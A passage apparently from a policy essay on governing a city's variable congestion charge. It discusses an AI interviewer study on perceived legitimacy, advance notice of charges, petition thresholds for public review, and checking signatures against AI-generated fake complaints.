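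AI might help people on the losing side of a decision feel heard. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy and a display shows these next to the policy's predicted support. In an experiment with 181 participants, all of whom saw decisions that went against their preferences, using the display made the process seem more legitimate to them. This is encouraging, but feeling that a process is legitimate doesn't give people a reason to accept the decision. A council could use the same display to make people feel better about a bad target, so it should have to show what it changed in response to the experiences it collected.

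Advance notice is the easiest remedy. If the city announces each new charge three weeks ahead, a driver can arrange to share a car or take the bus, whereas commuters on Interstate 66 couldn't know the toll until shortly before they had to pay it. With notice, the charge responds a little later to congestion, which hardly matters for a system that acts once a quarter. The delay would defeat the purpose of a toll that changes every six minutes, so such a toll needs a published maximum instead.

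Notice is more useful if people can act on what they learn. The mandate could let 3,000 drivers, or 5% of those who pay, force the council to review the formula in public and vote within 60 days on whether to keep it. The 300 exempt drivers could never collect that many signatures alone, so a fifth of any group that the mandate treats separately should also be enough, which for them means 60 people. The charge should stay in force during the review unless the auditor has found an error. Otherwise, any well-organised group could keep it suspended by filing repeated petitions. The city should check every signature against its billing accounts or the electoral roll, because software can now produce 3,000 convincing complaints in an afternoon.
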